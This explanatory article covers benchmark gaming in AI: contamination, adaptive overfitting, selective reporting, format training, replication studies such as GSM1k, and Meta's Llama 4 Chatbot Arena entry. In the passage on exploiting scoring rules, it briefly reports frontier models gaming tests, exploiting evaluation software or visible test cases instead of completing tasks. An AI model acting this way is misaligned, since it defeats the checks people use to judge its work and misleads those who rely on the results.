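# Benchmark gaming in AI: how models are tuned to public general and medical tests, and what guards against it

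## Goodhart's law and the ways a benchmark score can be inflated

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 110 critical studies, describes a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that together stand for some task or ability. The test data, or test set, usually pairs each question with its correct answer, and the metric turns the model's answers into a number.

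A test set must be separate from the model's training data. A model that saw a question in training may answer it from memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model could have worked it out. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes the traditional recipe, in which builders may do whatever they like with the training set and the resulting models are ranked by their performance on the test set. A leaderboard is a public table of these rankings. Hardt notes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had recommended locking them in a vault.

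AI laboratories have commercial reasons to care about their benchmark rankings. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories use coding scores to promote new models, and customers use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. Chief executives tell shareholders their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and Hardt recalls an upset on reasoning benchmarks that shook stock markets around the world. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The European Union's AI Act also includes benchmarks among the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

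Benchmark scores can also redirect research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how the AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the American military's research agency, a result that helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the deep learning boom.

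When this much depends on a benchmark score, people will work to raise the score itself. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is very expensive, but that how to do it is far clearer than how to build a meaningful benchmark.

### From monetary targets to test scores

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target measures of the money supply in order to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that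 July, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He says that he meant the line as a joke and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law concerns real regularities that break down when someone tries to use them for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in one season may well predict births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

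According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin reworded Goodhart's remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The sentence most people now quote is from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI the measure is the benchmark score, and it becomes a target when developers train and choose their models to raise it. The adage is too blunt to be much use on its own, because a measure under pressure may lose a little of its value or nearly all of it, depending on the mechanism.

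### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms behind the law. It distinguishes a goal, which someone cares about but cannot observe directly, from a proxy, which they can observe and act on. For benchmarks, the goal is ability and the proxy is the score.

Regressional Goodhart can inflate a top score without any misconduct. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest proxy value tends to include a large positive error. The top scorer among forty nearly equal models, for example, probably leads partly by luck. Suppose ability across models has a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 6, the error has a standard deviation of 3, and both are normally distributed. Then, on average, 36/(36 + 9), or four fifths, of a model's distance from the mean reflects ability, and the best estimate of the ability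 behind a score of 75 is 72. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. On a benchmark, once the leading models answer nearly all the sound questions, most of the remaining points may come from questions with faulty answer keys. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. Of these, 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

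In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains this with the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so length and quality are correlated in ordinary data, but training a model to write longer answers does not make them better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. A benchmarking equivalent is a laboratory that trains on a leaderboard's questions because buyers use the leaderboard to choose models.

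*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's regressional variant does not feel like anything the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The history weakens the first objection, because the central banks had picked whichever measure had the best record so far, and that selection alone made some disappointment likely. The second is harder to answer, since the adversarial label covers practices that call for different remedies. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the four variants are candidate explanations. It takes separate evidence to show which mechanism produced a suspicious score.

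How much harm the error does depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the harm is mild, and a higher score still indicates a better model on average. When very large discrepancies are common enough (when the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), the relationship reverses among the highest scores, where a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. On a leaderboard, ordinary luck makes the leaders' real advantage smaller than their scores suggest, while a few models with very large undeserved gains could take the top places ahead of better models.

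### The score as a sum

Luck falls on all models alike, and gaming does not, so it helps to give gaming a term of its own:

observed score = ability + test-specific gain + noise

Ability here means the average score a model would get over many fresh, soundly graded tests of the same kind and difficulty. The test-specific gain is an advantage the model has on this test but would lose on such a fresh one. Noise is chance variation in which questions the test contains and how the model answers them. It averages zero for a model that was not selected by its score.

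Take two models and ignore noise for the moment.

| | Ability | Test-specific gain | Score on public test | Score on fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 8 | 74 | 66 |

Model B leads by four points on the public test but trails by four on the fresh one. The order changes because B's gain of 8 points is larger than the 4-point difference in ability. With a gain of 3, B would have scored 69 on the public test. That score would still be inflated, but B would rank behind A, and a buyer who looked only at the ranking would have chosen correctly.

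In practice, a fresh test is rarely exactly as difficult as the old one. If it is five points harder for every model, A falls from 70 to 65 and B from 74 to 61. A's 5-point fall reflects difficulty alone, and the additional 8 points in B's fall are its test-specific gain. A drop in one model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far comparable models dropped. Hardt similarly observes that on the older image benchmarks, the ranking of models carried over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but the accuracy figures did not.

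A difference between two benchmark scores can also be due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets about 70% right has a standard error of roughly two points. If two such models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about three points, so a four-point lead could easily be chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

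Hardt also proposes dealing with unequal preparation without writing a new test, by training every model on the same task-specific material before the evaluation. If that preparation gave both models the full 8 points, A would score 78 and B 74, and the ranking would again follow ability. The method assumes that the extra training prepares every model about equally, and it requires access to the models' training, which companies do not always grant.

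### Five routes to a test-specific gain

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, which includes benchmarks and the forum posts and code repositories that reproduce them. Filters that search for matching strings catch verbatim copies, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a paraphrased test item can get past them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. Such a check covers the tasks a team has assembled itself, but not the web text the underlying model was trained on earlier.

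Contamination is even harder for outsiders to detect. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise a review of 55 studies which concluded that no existing method detects contamination reliably across all its types and all levels of access to a model. They also mention an experiment in which researchers masked wrong options in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess them. A wrong option is hard to deduce, so a correct guess suggests that the model had seen the question. Models have also reproduced reference solutions to problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

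A developer can train a model on material that resembles the test without using any leaked questions. It can commission thousands of practice questions in the benchmark's format and on its most common topics, or train the model against a published marking scheme, as is possible with the medical benchmark HealthBench. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who "crammed better for the test". *BAITBENCH* counts datasets derived from a benchmark as a form of contamination, but it is useful to distinguish them from leaked questions because a search for leaks will not find them. This method is also the hardest to distinguish from honest improvement. Practice problems teach mathematics as well as test technique, so any gain that carries over to fresh problems counts as ability, and only the rest is specific to the test.

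Adaptive overfitting comes from repeatedly using the same test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer scores a hundred versions on the same 500 questions, and every version has a true ability of 70%. Chance will typically move each score about two points up or down. If the errors are independent, the best version will score around 75%, but it will fall back to about 70% on a fresh test. The extra five points come from selecting the version with the luckiest score, which can happen even if the developer never looks at the questions.

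In theory, reusing a test set can inflate scores substantially. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) start from a known worst case for yes-or-no problems. Someone who tests *k* models on the same *n* examples, designing each model in light of the earlier results, can build one whose score overstates its accuracy by on the order of √(*k*/*n*). With 100 models and 10,000 examples, that is about ten percentage points, up to a constant factor. Feldman and colleagues prove that this worst-case overstatement shrinks as the number of possible answers to each question grows.

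They also report little concrete evidence of the effect in popular benchmarks of the time. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found similar results in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one test set, which determined a public ranking, while a separate set that the organisers used only once determined the final ranking. A comparison of the two rankings showed little sign of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about repeated testing alone, but it has less bearing on language models that may have trained on the test questions.

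Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results. A laboratory may run a model five times and report only the best run, or leave out of its launch table the benchmarks on which a rival did better. Landgrebe and Smith report that Singh and colleagues found some companies had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and published only the best performer. The best-known dispute over that leaderboard concerned Meta's Llama 4. The arithmetic is the same as for the hundred versions above, but adaptive overfitting changes which model the developer goes on to build, whereas selective reporting can leave the model unchanged and affect only what readers see.

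The remaining way to inflate a score is to exploit the scoring rule, so that a model earns points its answers do not deserve. Many benchmarks now use a second language model as a grader, and Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which such graders favoured longer answers and responded to citations and formatting whether or not the content was right. In programming tests, a model can write code that passes the visible checks without solving the problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on frontier models that exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. New questions do not expose this kind of gain if the same flawed grader marks them, so the scoring rule needs to change as well.

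Of the five, only selective reporting requires a deliberate act, since somebody has to decide what to publish, and even that person may be following the custom of the field without meaning to mislead. Contamination can be an accident of web scraping, and adaptive overfitting can follow from ordinary diligence in testing. Reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to score higher, can teach it to exploit a grader that its developers believed to be sound. Training on lookalike material is usually a choice, but people often make it because they believe it teaches the underlying skill. The term "benchmark gaming" covers all of these practices, intended or not. Any of them can also be deliberate, and nobody can tell from the score, since model B's eight extra points look the same whether they came from accidental scraping or a manager's decision. Establishing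 intent requires records of what the developer did. To establish the inflation itself, Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail, with checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaned subset of the questions.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Eriksson and colleagues list it as a problem in its own right, alongside the gaming of results. The two problems are separate because "ability" in the score equation means ability at the kind of task the test contains. Model A has an uninflated 70 and would score 70 on a fresh test too, but it may not be good at the job the benchmark's name suggests.

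A medical exam question, for instance, usually supplies the relevant findings and a short list of possible answers, whereas a patient at home may leave out the decisive symptom and has no list to offer. A model could answer every exam question by sound reasoning, without having seen any of them before, and still serve that patient badly. Eriksson and colleagues give another example, in which a test built from English-language data is taken to represent culture as a whole.

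The two faults need different checks. A new test of the same design can reveal contamination or adaptive overfitting, but it will repeat any weakness in the design. To detect weak construct validity, researchers have to compare scores with how well models do in actual use. Keeping the questions secret does not help with this. Conversely, some benchmarks consist of realistic, well-chosen tasks whose answers have leaked.

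A benchmark can also lose validity after its designers have established it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests whose results are correlated, partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill, the correlation is likely to weaken, even if nobody has seen the questions in advance. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts real performance well among models not tuned to it may predict it less well once developers tune models to it.

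## Rewritten tests: ImageNet and grade-school mathematics

The most direct way to measure how much of a score is specific to one test is to write a second test by the same method and see how far the scores fall. Researchers first tried this on a large scale in image classification, where teams had competed on the same public images for almost ten years and adaptive overfitting could have built up.

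### New images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet tests whether a model can name what a photograph shows. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took the ImageNet photographs from the original source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. As the ImageNet team had done, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select the images of a given class from grids of 48 candidates. The CIFAR-10 images came from the same parent collection as the originals, and two graduate students on the research team labelled them.

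Every model did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, since it moves a score on 10,000 images by about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts, which match the terms of the score equation fairly well. The adaptivity gap is the gain from tuning to the old test images, the distribution gap is any difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and the rest is sampling error. Separating the first two requires comparing many models, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, so the progress made on the old test should have been smaller on the new one.

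They found the opposite. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, two models with 70% and 80% on the old test get 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, so a lead of ten points grows to about eleven. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. The ranking barely changed, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, an earlier trial on CIFAR-10 alone, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had found the same pattern, with drops of 4 to 10 points that were smaller for newer models.

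The more likely cause is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters by assembling three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. Average accuracy was 2 points above the original test on the set of images that the most workers had selected for each class, and 12 points below it on the set that matched the original test's selection rates as closely as they could manage. That 14-point difference is about as large as the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet and its close equivalents.

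They also give a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and leave the order alone. Suppose each model has a single skill level *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, through the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, then

accuracy = Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(1 + *σ*²) )

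With *σ* = 1, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 92% to 86% for a model with skill 2, and from 76% to 64% for a model with skill 1. The better model loses less. Their order cannot change, because accuracy always rises with *s*.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument from the slope. A harder test by itself widens the gaps between high-scoring models, so there could still be some overfitting even when the slope is a little above 1. Recht and colleagues concede a related point, that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Their experiment does rule out the worst case, in which later models improved only on the old test images.

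### Grade-school mathematics

Language models may have been trained on the test questions, a concern that did not arise with the ImageNet networks. GSM8K was an obvious test to check for this. OpenAI published it in 2021, with about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By mid-2024 the top models were scoring over 95% on it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a replica of GSM8K, called GSM1k, for the data company Scale AI. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones without using language models. Each new problem had a set number of solution steps, so that the mix of step counts matched GSM8K's. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108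 drafts, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. Because models make more mistakes with larger numbers, the team then discarded problems until the size of the answers also matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

As with ImageNet, scores might drop because the new test is harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

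The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size and version, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker form of the pattern. This consistency within families matters because a gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be luck, though a gap of 8 is very unlikely to be. For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between its scores on two tests of about 1,200 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points.

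The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both tests. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the old questions no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores. A company would be unlikely to clean the data only for its largest model.

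Even a model with a clearly inflated score could be quite capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, matching Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

To test whether leaked questions explained the gaps, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, assuming it would be higher for text the model had trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a stronger link, but the paper's other statistics fit the weaker reading better.) Leakage therefore probably played a part, but some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability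 but had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training material similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release, either of which would inflate a score without any leak.

### Altered tests and newer models

GSM1k is less useful now. School arithmetic no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, and Scale AI had committed to publishing the problems by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on them.

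Newer work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives some evidence that model rankings hold up on a variant of a test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, ran models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Yi and Hunyuan families on GSM8K and on a variant called GSM-plus-mini, and the two rankings largely agreed. The same models ranked quite differently on MathQA, a mathematics benchmark with a different format.

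A harsher test keeps the problem but changes the programming language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The best model solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, invented mostly as curiosities, the best score in any language was about 11%, even when the model could run its code and correct it up to five times. They found 11 public code repositories tagged with the name of one of these languages, Shakespeare, compared with more than 680,000 for Python.

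This 89-point gap bears on construct validity, because it limits what a Python score can show about programming in general. It doesn't show that the Python score is inflated, since a model that solves every problem in Python can program in Python. GSM1k matched the difficulty of the original test, whereas these languages are awkward by design, and most human programmers would also struggle to write a sorting routine in one that has only eight commands.

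### Training on the test task

GSM1k has the same format as GSM8K, so it cannot show whether developers prepared a model for that format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer can do it without training the model on any test questions, for instance by mixing other questions and answers into the general training text or by choosing the blend of web text that produces the best benchmark results.

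Researchers disagree on whether this is cheating. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive an evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and everyone else took it up.

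Their experiment used 56 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns models into chatbots. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such methods. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, the large multiple-choice test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

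Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same data. To prepare the models for MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. After this, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either test.

Leaked questions could have produced the original lead, so the researchers kept the questions and changed the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the evaluator checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with the four options listed, newer models led by about as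 much as they had on MMLU. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. A model that had memorised the questions should have had some advantage in both formats. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, but did not necessarily know more.

This skill counts as ability in the score equation because it carries over to any new multiple-choice test. The mistake is treating MMLU as a measure of knowledge alone.

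The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 practice problems improves a model's mathematics as well as preparing it for the test. The gap may have disappeared because the newer models had only been better prepared for the test, or because they were better at mathematics and the older models caught up by training on the same problems.

Wang and Heckel used a gentler preparation that helps separate the two. Their method trains a model on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding the model for giving the answer it reaches most often over many attempts. This mostly reinforces what a model can already do. They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions started with an average lead of 27 points over the base model,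 and almost all of it vanished after this training. To check that the models were not just adapting to the particular test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained on half of one benchmark and tested on the other half, and got nearly identical scores. Much of the supposed gain in reasoning was therefore already latent in the base model. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs and kept its lead.

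### When the ranking survives

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the work on test-task training, defends benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He argues that their main scientific product is model rankings, because rankings carry over between datasets and accuracy figures do not. For example, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. He also cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images so that it would resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

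That is strong evidence for cases where models are trained on much the same data. This was true of the ImageNet experiments, and the researchers made sure of it on ImageNot, so no network had training data that prepared it better for the test. Language model developers each choose their own data and often keep it secret, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings.

Unequal tuning reverses the order of two models only when the difference in their gains is larger than the difference in their ability, as it was for models A and B in the earlier example. A gain of 8 points will not lift a very weak model past a very strong one, but models with similar scores can change places for almost any reason. Even on ImageNet, the first-place model dropped to third on the new images and the fourth-place model rose to first; only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test. On GSM1k, Zhang and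 colleagues still counted the Mistral models among the strongest open ones after allowing for their inflated scores, but several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems.

Language models in general differ enough in their preparation for tests to affect their rankings. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised the preparation of 56 models, the models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved by 21, and 4.8 places on MMLU. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the amount of computing used to train them.

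Equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more closely. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's training material. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time after it. Between the two medical benchmarks in the set, tau rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

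The adjusted ranking shows which model would be best after further training, which matters to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. Someone who will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary ranking, which shows how it performs now. For that user, a model's good preparation is a real advantage if the user's tasks resemble the test. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their method as a complement to ordinary testing.

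They also had to leave out models above 14 billion parameters because of the cost, and the method works only on models that outsiders can train. The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so a buyer usually has to rely on fresh questions, which do not correct for practice in the format.

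## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena gets fresh questions by letting the public write them. A visitor types a prompt and reads two models' answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers, and the site reveals the models' names after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The votes feed a public leaderboard.

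Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that grew out of it was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) presented the site's design as an answer to the contamination of fixed test sets, and found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements. Because the site had no fixed questions or answer key, developers seemed to have little to tune a model to.

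### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chiang and colleagues instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking players in games and sports. It gives each model a strength *ξ*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*ξ*_B − *ξ*_A))

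The site's software looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair of models that visitors see often, so that popular pairings do not dominate the result. The leaderboard then stretches the strengths onto a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With ratings *R* on that scale, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

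A model rated 1417 should therefore beat one rated 1317 with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess rating system the site first used.

The leading models are now much closer together than that. In early September 2026, the top-ranked model had 1507 points and the twelfth had 1489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader to the twelfth model about 53% of the time.

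Ratings become more precise with more votes. Each vote between evenly matched models is close to a coin toss, so a rating's standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. For the September leader, with 27,189 votes, this formula gives a standard error of 2 points and a 95% margin of about 4, compared with the published margin of 5.

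### The two Mavericks

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, a small one called Scout and a mid-size one called Maverick. Its announcement gave Maverick an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* puts that rating above that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

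In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta credited the Chatbot Arena rating to an "experimental chat version". Testers soon noticed that this version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the model Meta had released to the public. Meta described the experimental version as optimised for "conversationality".

A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, spread at the same time. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* recounts an online post about an employee who had supposedly resigned over the practice. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reproduces a statement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI division, who replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early implementations that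 still needed fixing. The Arena rating has no bearing on this accusation, since visitors write their own prompts and there is no test set to train on.

LMArena responded within days, writing that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to test the public version, and said it would update its policies.

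The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April post shown in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Nine months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had improved the scores by choosing different models for different benchmarks. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

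Al-Dahle's division built Llama 4, and LeCun did not lead the team, so his account comes from a senior colleague rather than the person who made the decision. It supports the charge that Meta matched models to benchmarks, and suggests that Meta did so beyond the Arena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle, because using different models for different tests is different from training on the test questions.

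### Private variants and unequal data

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had tested on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited records of about 2 million battles (the site's word for a single comparison) involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

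LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and decide what to release. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from a university. A separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta.

Developers also gain data from these tests, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Developers whose models appear more often therefore collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%.

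Old Chatbot Arena prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To estimate how much such data could help, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, with the same amount of training each time. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

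| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The MMLU result is weak evidence for that, because training on chat prompts would probably not teach a model more facts, even if it made the model a better assistant. A stronger test would have used new chat prompts from people who do not visit the Arena.

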